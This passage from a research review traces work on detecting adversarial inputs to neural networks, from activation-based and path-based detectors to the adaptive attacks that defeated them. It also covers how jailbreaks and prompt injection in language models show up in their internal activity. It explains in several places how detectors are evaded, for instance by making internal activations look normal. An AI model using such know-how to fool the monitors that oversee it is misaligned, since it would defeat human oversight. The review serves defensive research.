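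A third detector of inner activity, kernel density estimation, measured how close an input's activations in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the same label. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the adversarial copy looked more typical of its new class than the original had looked of its own, so a detector that looks for atypical activations cannot work there.

One detector worked on handwritten digits only because of a quirk in the dataset. The pixels around the edge of these images are almost always exactly black, and the detector was picking up the slight brightening that standard attacks cause there. It did not distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

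All ten detectors failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker, who searched for an image that would both fool the classifier and pass the detector. One defence added an extra output class for adversarial examples and caught 98.5% of them on digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector that read the inner layers forced a change about a third larger, which was still invisible. Kernel density estimation did better on digits, where the change had to grow to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

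The detector that switched off random neurons performed best. It caught 95% of the zero-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector looked fairly robust because it still caught 60% of the examples. They then worked out why their search was going badly and redesigned it, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it had to change images about five times as much as an attack on an undefended network, but people still could not see the change.

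An attacker with limited knowledge did nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge. Carlini and Wagner split the digits in half, gave one half to the attacker and trained the defender on the other. Adversarial examples built on the attacker's copy of the extra-class defence fooled the defender's copy 98% of the time, and the changes were only 4% larger than those needed without a defence.

Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Those that relied on a second neural network did worst, unsurprisingly, since the second network has the same weakness as the first. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. They asked designers of future detectors to test them against an informed attacker and on more than handwritten digits, and to report the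 detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Storing the patterns seen in training

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a simpler way to read neuron activity, with self-driving cars in mind. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless the total they receive is positive. For a given input, the monitor records only whether such a neuron is on or off.

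To build the monitor, the developer picks a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features, and records each neuron as 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. If six neurons have the activations 2.1, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 and 1.3, the result is the binary word 101001. After training the network, the developer runs all the training images through it again. For each class, the monitor stores the words from the images that the network correctly assigned to that class.

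An ordinary new image often produces a word that differs slightly from every stored one. The monitor therefore also accepts any word within a Hamming distance of γ from a stored word, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions. For example, when γ is 1, 101000 is close enough to the stored word 101001, but 100000 is not, because it differs in two positions.

In use, the network classifies the image, for example as a stop sign. The monitor then computes the image's word and looks for it in the set for stop signs. If the word is missing, the monitor warns that nothing similar in training supports the decision. The network's answer doesn't change.

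The lookup is fast because a compact data structure, the binary decision diagram, holds the whole set of words. In practice the diagram can handle about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the developer monitors only the neurons with the most influence on the class in question.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two networks. In a network for handwritten digits, they monitored a layer of 40 neurons. In a network for German traffic signs, they monitored a quarter of an 84-neuron layer, and only for the stop sign class. The table gives the share of validation images that raised a warning, and the share of those warnings in which the network had misclassified the image.

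| Network | Allowed distance γ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.1% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.2% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.5% |

With a larger γ, a warning is more likely to mark a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of images, or 119 in 10,000. On 10,000 images, the monitor would raise 766 warnings at γ = 0, including 82 of the 119 errors. At γ = 2 it would raise 60 warnings and catch 19 errors. The stop sign figures look better but probably rest on very few images. All the percentages fit a set of 240 images, in which case the 54.5% represents six errors among eleven warnings.

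The monitor was meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, not attacks. In the paper's example, a network that was never trained on scooters classifies one as a car, and the monitor flags the pattern as new. Developers could also take frequent warnings as a sign that road conditions had drifted away from the training data. Cheng and colleagues did not test the monitor against attacks, but they pointed out that it has an advantage over trained detectors of adversarial examples, because a warning always means the pattern is absent from the stored set.

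There is no matching guarantee when the monitor raises no warning. At γ = 2, 100 of the 119 errors on digits produced familiar patterns. Those errors were accidental, whereas an attacker would search for such inputs and would need to reach only one accepted word for the wrong class. A larger γ makes this easier, because with 40 neurons and γ = 2 each stored word admits up to 820 others. The monitor might still catch attacks that aren't designed to evade it, but these experiments don't show how many.

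Later versions had the same purpose. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe monitors that store each neuron's lowest and highest activation instead of its on-off state, and others that compare binary words directly on graphics processors. They present all of these as ways to spot inputs unlike the training data, and note that the field still lacks a rigorous way to design and validate them. The monitors record the neurons' values but not the connections that produced them, which other researchers had begun to track.

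### Training a classifier on activations

Two other systems did target attackers. Instead of listing normal patterns, they learned from examples of both normal and adversarial activity.

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA* (Dense-Layer-Analysis), used the activations of dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. They generated adversarial examples for the network they wanted to protect, then ran ordinary and adversarial images through it and joined the activations of all its dense layers into one list per image. They trained a second network, the "alarm model", to tell from each list whether the image was adversarial. They trained a separate alarm model for each of five attacks, and another for all the attacks together.

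They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. A perfect detector scores 1. When an alarm model was tested on the same attack it was trained on, the scores were at least 0.975 on digits but only 0.73 to 0.86 on CIFAR-10. On average, the alarm models flagged 2% of ordinary digits and missed 1% of attacks, while on CIFAR-10 they flagged 22% of ordinary images and missed 16% of attacks.

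Sperl and colleagues argued that their method would most likely also catch future attacks, because alarm models often detected attacks they had not been trained on. The evidence for this is mixed, since the alarm models' F1 scores on CIFAR-10 averaged only about 0.50 against the strongest of the five attacks, the one from the 2017 retest.

Unlike many designers of detectors, they also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew everything about the network and the alarm model. They used Carlini and Wagner's published objective and code. On digits, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but the average change had to be 62% larger than without the alarm model. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the average ℓ2 change rose from 0.14 to 5.06. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 5.06 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 23/255, which people would probably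 notice.

The CIFAR-10 result could mean that the alarm model severely restricts attackers, or that the borrowed attack was poorly suited to it. The first adaptive attack on the random-neuron detector had also looked weak until Carlini and Wagner redesigned it. The 84.1% attack success rate is therefore a minimum, and a better attack may need far less than 5.06.

The second system, *RAID*, used a smaller set of activations. Eniser and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation on ordinary and adversarial images and discarded the half with the smallest differences. They picked 64 of the remaining neurons at random and trained a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) on their activations. Monitoring 256 neurons instead of 64 made almost no difference.

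Trained and tested on six attacks together, the detector caught 99% of adversarial examples on both datasets. At the same setting, it also wrongly flagged 16% of ordinary digits and 34% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, despite an AUC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

Detection was almost perfect for the three attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. But Eniser and colleagues let these attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3, or about 77/255, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common on CIFAR-10, and larger changes are presumably easier to detect. When they trained the detector only on these attacks, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.54 for attacks with an ℓ2 limit, barely better than guessing.

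To defend against attackers who know about the detector, they proposed a version called P-RAID. It trains a pool of 32 random forests, each on different neurons, and picks one at random for every input. They argued that an attacker would have to fool all the forests at once, and that this is infeasible because the defender can make the pool as large as needed and mix different kinds of classifier. They showed that the pool detects ordinary attacks as well as a single forest does. However, they ran no adaptive attack on either version, although they did adjust one attack to expose a weakness in a competing detector.

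The argument for P-RAID has a gap, because all the forests read the same network and an input whose activations closely match those of an ordinary image could pass every one of them. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated randomisation as a defence in 2017 by searching for examples that worked across many random draws. P-RAID may be harder to fool than a single forest, but nobody has measured by how much.

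### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly all newly published defences came with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were any good. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of which used detectors, and got around all thirteen with known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it for the new one. The adaptive test in *DLA*, which was not among the thirteen, had reused an attack in much the same way.

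Their clearest analysis was of the detector from the paper "The Odds are Odd". It adds random noise to an input many times and measures how the network's class scores change. Its designers assumed that an ordinary image would keep roughly the same scores and an adversarial one would not. The designers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and their tests included an attack built to withstand noise.

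Tramèr and colleagues found that the detector appeared to work because of side effects of two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent raises the loss as far as it can, which makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong answer. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop as soon as the label flips, so their examples sit abnormally close to the boundary between two classes, and a little noise moves them back across it. The detector responded to both traits, but an adversarial example doesn't need to have either.

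In the retest, the researchers therefore searched for altered images whose class scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The first version of this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A more elaborate detector, which used ten sources of noise and needed thousands of evaluations per image, caught 10%. When the researchers also made the examples as stable under noise as ordinary images, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged harmless inputs.

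This is strong evidence against the assumption behind many detectors of neuron activity, because the attack worked by making the network's internal values look normal. Tramèr and colleagues found that matching activations this way was effective against many detectors. They also noted that the same detector might do better on an adversarially trained network, because such networks make it hard to imitate the scores of another class, but they left this question open. They didn't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences were worthless.

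### Turning a detector into a classifier

The retests had broken detectors one at a time, each with its own attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), first released in 2021, gave a general reason to distrust claims of robust detection. Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though a very slow one.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε of x. Requiring a correct label for x excludes the useless detector that rejects everything.

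An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z, and the slow classifier receives only z. It runs the detector on z and returns the detector's label if the detector accepts z. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the points within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may stop at some other point, but the label will still be right. Any point it can reach is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the point is at most ε from x. Within that distance the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label. The label is also right if the detector accepts z straight away, since z is within ε/2 of x.

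For example, if the detector's budget is 8/255, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255. The search can move each pixel by up to another 4/255, so it stays within 8/255 of the original. The resulting classifier is robust at 4/255 on every image where the detector was robust at 8/255, and it is at least as accurate on unaltered images.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

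Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. It loses some clean accuracy because it may reject ordinary images on which the classifier was not robust. If computing time is ignored, the option to reject inputs therefore increases the perturbation size a defence can withstand by at most a factor of two.

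Nobody could run the slow classifier in practice, because searching every point around an image with a deep network is intractable, but it is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy claimed for each of 14 detectors at that detector's own budget, then compared it with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half that budget. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

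For example, one detector from 2021 was tested on CIFAR-10, and its designers reported 5% ordinary errors, at most 19% missed attacks and at most 20% false positives at an ℓ2 budget of 4. Even if none of these failures overlap, the detector handles at least 56% of images correctly. A slow classifier would then have a robust accuracy of 56% at a budget of 2, where the best real classifier managed 10%. The same paper claimed good detection on handwritten digits at a budget of 8.9. That is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

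Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so the most likely explanation is that the claims were wrong. The proof does not rule out that a detector's designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr thought this implausible because the slow classifier needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seemed to be the main limit on robust classifiers. Adversarial training could already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but this robustness did not carry over well to new images. However, nobody has proved that unlimited computing time during classification would not help.

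A detector can pass this check and still be worthless. "The Odds are Odd" was one of the two that passed, because its claims implied 66% robust accuracy at half its perturbation budget, below the 79% that the best classifiers already reached. Yet its detection rate had fallen to zero in the 2020 retest.

Detectors with a mathematical guarantee fit the theory well. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier with a guarantee had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector that ran fast enough to use had 37% at 8/255. This also shows that detection can still be useful despite the proof, because a practical detector that covers twice the budget of a practical classifier would be a real gain for a service that can tolerate rejecting inputs.

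The proof also covers only some kinds of attack. It requires a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure for printed patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, does not satisfy it. The proof also concerns the worst possible input within the attacker's budget, so a detector could still catch less capable attackers.

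Five years after the proof, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still found no defence that was all of scalable, provably robust and robust in practice against the range of attacks that matter for deployed models.

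## 2017 to 2026: detectors that look for rarely used connections

Most of the detectors described so far read the values of neurons and ignore the connections between them. A smaller group of researchers thought the connections would be more revealing. Engineers can often delete ("prune") most of a trained network's connections without making it less accurate. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) inferred that ordinary inputs rely on a small, well-trained part of the network, which they called its "highway edges" (an edge is a connection). They proposed that adversarial examples also use connections that training left nearly useless.

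The two main research groups defined "rarely used" differently. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, found the connections that matter most for an input and checked whether they also mattered for training images of the predicted class. A connection that fails this check is unusual for that class but may often be active for other classes. Goibert and colleagues selected the connections whose weights had grown least during training, whatever the input. Neither group counted how often a connection is active, so "rarely used" only loosely describes what they measured.

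### Why training might leave connections idle

Images of handwritten digits, for example, have black borders, and the network receives a black pixel as zero. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, so if a pixel is zero in every training image, its weights get no adjustment from the data and keep their random starting values. This does no harm on ordinary digits, because the network multiplies those weights by zero. But if an attacker brightens the pixel, the untrained weights can affect the network's output.

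Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a more general version of this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They considered data that never varies in some directions of the input space, where a direction can be a single pixel, as above, or a fixed combination of many pixels. If only the first layer of a two-layer network is trained, that layer's weights keep their starting values along the unused directions. They showed that a small change to the input along those directions is very likely to flip the network's answer, and that the same change works on many inputs.

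Their upper limit on the size of this change is proportional to √(d/ℓ), where d is the number of input dimensions and ℓ is the number of unused directions. This factor is about 1.4 if half of the directions are unused and 10 if 1% are. An attacker therefore needs a smaller change when there are more unused directions. Using smaller starting weights, or penalising large weights during training, made the network more robust to such changes.

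Real networks and real images fit these assumptions only roughly. The proof needs far more unused directions than neurons, a condition few practical networks would meet. In CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation. The remaining 10% is spread over the other directions, so few of them are completely unused. Based on experiments, Melamed and colleagues suggested that the effects of starting weights and penalties might extend to deeper networks, but they wrote that it is still not well understood why trained networks are so vulnerable.

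### The effective path of an input

Qiu and colleagues borrowed their method from software engineering, where developers record which parts of a program run most often. They called the connections that matter most for a given input its "effective path".

The extraction starts at the output neuron of the predicted class and works backwards. A neuron's value, before the activation function, is the sum of the contributions (activation × weight) from its incoming connections. The method ranks these contributions and keeps the fewest connections that together supply at least a share θ of the neuron's value. In symbols, it looks for the smallest set K such that

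Σ over k in K of aₖwₖ ≥ θ · z

where aₖ is the activation arriving on connection k, wₖ is its weight and z is the neuron's value. The method then does the same for each neuron at the other end of a kept connection, and continues layer by layer to the input.

Qiu and colleagues found the usual path of each class by merging the effective paths of all its correctly classified training images. A connection belongs to the class path if it is in the effective path of at least one of those images. The overlap score of a new input is the share of its effective path that is also in the path of its predicted class.

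For example, suppose a neuron has four incoming connections, c1 to c4, and θ is 0.5. The method kept c1 and c2 for some training images of a class and c1 and c3 for others, so the class path is {c1, c2, c3}. A clean input produces contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. The largest is less than the required 5, but the two largest add up to 7, so the method keeps {c1, c2}. Both are in the class path, so the overlap is 1.

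An altered version of the input produces contributions of 1, 1, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. The kept contributions must now total at least 4.5, so the method keeps {c4, c3}. Only c3 is in the class path, so the overlap falls to 0.5. The neuron's value has hardly changed, so a monitor that recorded only whether this neuron was on or off would have recorded no difference. Connection c4 also contributed 1 on the clean input, but that was too little for it to be included in the path.

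Qiu and colleagues set θ to 0.5 and merged the paths of all training images in each of five networks. The merged path covered 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5 (a small digit classifier), 17.2% in VGG-16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. Most connections were therefore not among the most important for any training image. When the researchers switched off parts of the merged path, accuracy dropped immediately, which suggests that the method finds connections the network needs.

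Different classes use noticeably different paths. In the digit network, two classes shared, on average, about half of the connections in their combined paths. The digits 5 and 8, which look alike, shared more, and the path for 1 was the most distinctive.

On digits, nearly all ordinary test images had an overlap of 1, while most adversarial images scored lower. The two groups were less distinct in larger networks, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the overlap layer by layer. In AlexNet, all the attacks lowered the overlap in a similar pattern, with the largest drop in the middle layers.

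They concluded that attacks work through normally inactive paths, but one of their findings points to another possible explanation. When they traced the path that leads to the network's second choice of class, adversarial images overlapped with the usual path for that class more than ordinary images did, because the second choice for an adversarial image is often its true class. An image of a cat that the network mislabels as a dog still looks like a cat, and presumably still sends signals over connections that the network uses for cats. These connections are outside the usual path for dogs, but they are neither idle nor badly trained.

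Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how much of an adversarial image's path lies outside the merged path of all classes. Qiu and colleagues compared images only with the paths of single classes. Their detector can work under either explanation, so its success is weak evidence that attacks depend on rarely used connections.

### Detection results, cost and an adaptive test

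The detector takes a weighted sum, across all layers, of the overlaps with the predicted class and subtracts a similar sum for the class the network ranked second. It flags the image if the result is below a threshold. Qiu and colleagues set the layer weights using 10% of their adversarial examples and tested the detector on the other 90%. Because the attacks took so long to run on ImageNet, the researchers attacked only one of its test images per class.

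They used six attacks. Two change every pixel by a limited amount, one in a single step and the other in many. Two others search for the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance. The fifth changes as few pixels as possible, and the sixth places a conspicuous patch on the image.

For the five attacks other than the patch, the AUC on digits was between 0.92 and 0.95. On ImageNet it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for the multi-step attack. A detector with scores like these would probably raise many false alarms in a service where attacks are rare. Large changes to the image were easier to detect. The AUC on AlexNet rose to 0.94 when one of the attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, which takes a larger change. For patches, it reached 0.9 only when they were half the size of the image.

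The detector also worked on kinds of attack that were missing from its training examples, which was an advantage over its closest predecessor, critical data routing paths. That method finds the important channels in a network by retraining a set of gates for every image, which took 106 seconds per image on AlexNet and 406 on ResNet-50. Extracting the full effective path took 1.4 seconds on AlexNet and 68 on ResNet-50. Using only the last few layers gave nearly the same accuracy and took 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, which is still slow for a system that has to classify a stream of images.

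Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, tried to remove this delay with a specially designed chip. They recorded important neurons instead of connections, and tested several versions in simulation. The most accurate version took about 12 times as long as ordinary classification on AlexNet and 195 times as long on ResNet-18. The fastest added only 2.1% to the running time on AlexNet, but considerably more on ResNet-18. This version saves time by choosing the neurons with the highest activations in each layer, without tracing what they contribute to the answer. Its AUC on AlexNet was 0.03 lower than the 2019 detector's. The fastest detector in this line of work therefore no longer examines connections, and is closer to the detectors of neuron activity in the previous section.

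Gan and colleagues also tested their detector on AlexNet against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. This appears to be the only published adaptive test of a path detector. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught fewer of the attack's images than of ordinary adversarial examples. The detector's accuracy fell further as the attack took more layers into account. Gan and colleagues still concluded that the detector could withstand adaptive attacks.

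The test does not fully support that conclusion. The attack had no perturbation budget, so the result is hard to compare with results for other defences. The mean squared change was 0.007, or a typical change of about 21/255 per pixel value if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attack was also harder than necessary because it had to meet a stricter condition than the detector imposes. Gan and colleagues left a more intelligent search to future work. No independent team appears to have published a stronger attack on effective paths or on *Ptolemy*, so nobody knows how well they would protect against a skilled attacker.

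### The shape of the signal

Another line of work studies how active connections form larger structures. Gebhart and Schrater began it with *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017). They treated a network processing an input as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as lines. The strength of each line was the absolute value of activation × weight. They kept only the strongest 1% of connections in each layer, so their detector examined the most active part of the network.

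They tested it on a small digit classifier, using 450 ordinary and 450 adversarial images. Adversarial images tended to produce large, long-lasting structures containing more connections, so counting these connections worked well. For attacks that made the smallest possible change, the count missed 10 adversarial images and wrongly flagged 18 ordinary ones. For attacks designed to make the network confident in its wrong answer, it missed none and wrongly flagged 14. Both results came from the best setting of one threshold. At another setting, the same method missed 158 of the 450 smallest-change attacks.

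Gebhart and Schrater wrote that they could not think of a white-box attack that would significantly affect their detectors, but they did not try to build one. *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) developed the approach further and suggested that it could help explain why adversarial examples exist. Calculating these structures took a lot of computation even for small networks.

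### Connections that training did not strengthen

Goibert and colleagues used the same measure of strength, |activation × weight|, but applied it to the connections that their hypothesis singled out. For each connection, they compared the size of the weight after training with its size at the start, and kept those with the smallest value of

|w after training| − |w at the start|.

They called these connections "under-optimized". A weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.60 scores 0.55, and the method would normally leave it out. One that moves from 0.10 to 0.11 scores 0.01, and the method may keep it, which fits the term because training barely changed the weight. But a weight that shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02 scores −0.28, so the method selects it first, although training changed it a great deal. The measure therefore includes weights that training greatly reduced as well as those it barely changed.

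The selection depends only on the network, so the detector monitors the same connections for every input. Goibert and colleagues kept 2.5% of the connections in their digit-recognition network and 30% of those in the monitored layers of their CIFAR-10 network. They chose these percentages by testing which worked best.

The method then summarises how the selected connections join up. It adds them one at a time, strongest first. Small, separate clusters of neurons form, and later connections join them. A persistence diagram records the connection strength at which each cluster appeared and the strength at which it merged with an older one.

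Suppose neurons A and B have a connection of strength 5, C and D one of strength 4, and B and C one of strength 1. The cluster AB appears at 5 and the cluster CD at 4. They stay separate until the weak connection between B and C joins them at 1, so the diagram has a point at (4, 1) for CD. The older cluster AB never merges into another, so its lifetime counts as infinite. If the connection between B and C had a strength of 3.9, CD would disappear almost at once. Goibert and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to produce more clusters than ordinary ones, because their signals would scatter over many poorly trained connections. In the small digit network, counting the points was enough to show a difference.

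For larger networks they needed to compare whole diagrams, so they used the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures roughly how far the points in one diagram would have to move to match those in another. They converted this distance into a similarity score, known as a kernel, and gave it to a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns from ordinary examples alone and flags anything too different from them. Unlike the effective-path detector, it doesn't need adversarial examples for training, so it can't simply learn the characteristics of particular attacks.

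The tests used digits, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the black-box Boundary attack. Goibert and colleagues compared their detector with two well-known ones from 2018. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates the number of directions in which activations spread out around an input, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations are from those typical of each class.

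The new detector had the highest AUC in every combination on the first three datasets and roughly tied with the older ones on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.87 against PGD on house numbers with a budget of 0.01, compared with 0.78 for local intrinsic dimensionality and 0.71 for Mahalanobis. The older detectors had looked better in earlier papers partly because their designers trained them on adversarial examples. The original test of the Mahalanobis detector had also used much larger changes than its stated budget suggested.

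Detection was harder on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Goibert and colleagues used a ready-made network whose starting weights they didn't have, so they selected connections with small final weights instead. Their detector did clearly better than local intrinsic dimensionality against PGD, but neither method was much good at telling ordinary images from those produced by the other two attacks.

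The detector worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on ordinary ones, even though the attacks that succeed against adversarially trained networks differ from the usual ones. The two older detectors did worse on adversarially trained networks. A developer might therefore be able to combine the newer detector with adversarial training, although these tests did not measure how well the combination would withstand an attacker who knew about both defences.

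None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Goibert and colleagues pointed out that the detector also caught the Boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, and took this as evidence that gradient masking did not explain the detector's success. But the Boundary attack was designed only to fool the classifier, not to make the persistence diagram look normal. In the 2020 retest of thirteen defences, attacks that imitated normal internal activity worked against many detectors. No one appears to have published an attack of this kind on persistence diagrams. The computation would be awkward because the diagram depends on the order in which connections are added, but attackers have often overcome such obstacles.

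*Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (2024) replaced these hand-designed summaries with a second neural network that takes graphs as its input. In those graphs, the strength of a connection can be based on just the activation of the neuron it comes from. Such a detector can detect more complicated patterns, but it does not single out idle connections. Carlini and Wagner had also found that detectors based on a second neural network were the easiest to fool.

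### Are idle connections the cause?

These detectors can work even if the theory behind them is wrong. The most direct evidence for the theory comes from Goibert and colleagues, who found on CIFAR-10 that connections that had grown little during training gave a better AUC than well-trained ones. However, Gebhart and Schrater had already detected attacks on digits using only the strongest connections. Adversarial inputs seem to disturb the whole network, and it is unclear whether the disturbance in the rarely used connections causes the wrong answer or just accompanies it.

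Goibert and colleagues also allowed for attacks that exploit patterns that help to identify a class but that people cannot see. An image of a dog altered in this way contains some of what the network normally uses to recognise cats, so its signals could travel along the network's usual, well-trained paths. A detector that monitors rarely used connections might then find little out of the ordinary. Other attacks push an image in a direction that means nothing in the training data, which is where one would expect poorly trained connections to matter. Goibert and colleagues expected most attacks to fall somewhere between these extremes.

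Deleting the rarely used connections would be a better test of whether attacks depend on them. If they do, the pruned network should be harder to fool. Goibert and colleagues tried this on their small digit-recognition network and found that some pruning might help. The best result came from removing about 67% of connections. They described the wider evidence on pruning as unclear.

They also gave a mathematical argument for networks whose neurons output zero for negative totals. In these networks, the effect of a small change in a pixel on an output score is a sum over all active routes between the two, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. They argued that fewer routes should make the sum smaller and the network less sensitive. This isn't guaranteed, because the products can be positive or negative. If two routes contribute 3 and −2, the total is 1, and deleting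 the second raises it to 3.

Other researchers have reported conflicting results. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) linked robustness to sparsity, the share of connections or activations that are zero, in theory and in experiments. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) reported that sparse weights improved robustness. They also proposed making a large network more robust by giving it weights from a small one. But *HYDRA* (2020), which trained a separate network for each level of sparsity, found that robustness fell faster than clean accuracy as more connections were removed. The loss was smaller in larger networks.

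The disagreement may come partly from the training that accompanies pruning. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 50 papers and identified 26 methods for shrinking networks to save memory and computation while preserving robustness. Nearly all of them use adversarial training before, during or after pruning, so any robustness in the final network may come from that training. The original papers also used different attacks and experimental conditions, so Piras and colleagues built a common benchmark to retest the methods.

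None of these studies settles the question of cause. Many of the methods remove the smallest weights, which are not necessarily the ones that grew least, and retraining then changes the connections that remain. A cleaner experiment would delete the connections that Goibert and colleagues identified from one copy of the network, delete the same number at random from a second copy, and attack both without retraining. No such experiment appears to have been published for anything larger than a digit classifier. For now, pruning can make a robust network smaller, but there is little reason to rely on it as a defence on its own.

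### Large models

Nearly all of these experiments used image classifiers that are tiny by 2026 standards. No published study appears to have tested a detector of rarely used connections on a large language model, although some recent work comes close.

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for the connections that lead the 2023 language model Llama-2-7B-chat to comply with a jailbreak. They divided the model into components, such as attention heads, with about 1.6 million connections between them. Each connection carries many values, so it is much coarser than the single weights studied in image classifiers. The researchers then trained a mask to find a small set of connections that could reproduce the model's compliant answers.

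To test the result, the researchers removed 5% of the connections while the model produced the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply, then let the intact model write the rest. On 50 jailbreak prompts covering various kinds of harm, the model refused 80% of the time, compared with 30% when they replaced the first token with a random one. On a second set of prompts, about hacking and theft, the figures were 48% and 28%.

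This shows that a small share of the connections strongly influences whether a jailbreak succeeds, but not that these connections are normally idle. When Mehrbod and colleagues removed them for the whole reply, the model wrote nonsense, which suggests that it also uses them to write ordinary text. The researchers did not test harmless prompts, so nobody knows how often the method would make the model refuse a reasonable request.

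Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied the topological approach to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In their main analysis, they treated the model's activation at the end of each prompt as a point and studied the shape of the cloud formed by thousands of these points. Clouds from prompts containing an injected instruction were more spread out, and usually had fewer loops, than clouds from prompts without one. A simple classifier told the two kinds of cloud apart perfectly in all six models.

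Each cloud contained 4,096 prompts, however, so this classifier cannot be used to judge whether a single prompt is an attack. Standard linear classifiers can, and in Mistral 7B, one of the models, they were at least 99.5% accurate from the eighth layer on. Fay and colleagues presented their method mainly as a way to understand what attacks do inside a model. The pattern also appeared in attacks designed to evade a different activation-based detector, but nobody had designed an attack to evade this one.

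In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues came closer to following signals through the model. They compared the value at each position in one layer with the value at the same position in the next, and found that ordinary and injected prompts diverged sharply from about the twelfth layer of Mistral 7B onward. The difference vanished when they shuffled the positions, so it depended on how particular values changed from layer to layer. But they did not use the weights of the connections or look for connections rarely used in training.

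*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit of models that process both images and text, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The audit reports that rarely active features became much more prominent on difficult images, such as photographs of cluttered scenes. This is consistent with the idea that unusual inputs bring neglected parts of a network into use, but it concerns features rather than connections, and many of the images were naturally confusing ones that no attacker had altered. If ordinary but difficult photographs also activate rarely used parts of a model, a detector that watches for such activity could raise false alarms on the inputs where users most need an answer.

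## 2018 to 2026: how far adversarial training has taken image classifiers

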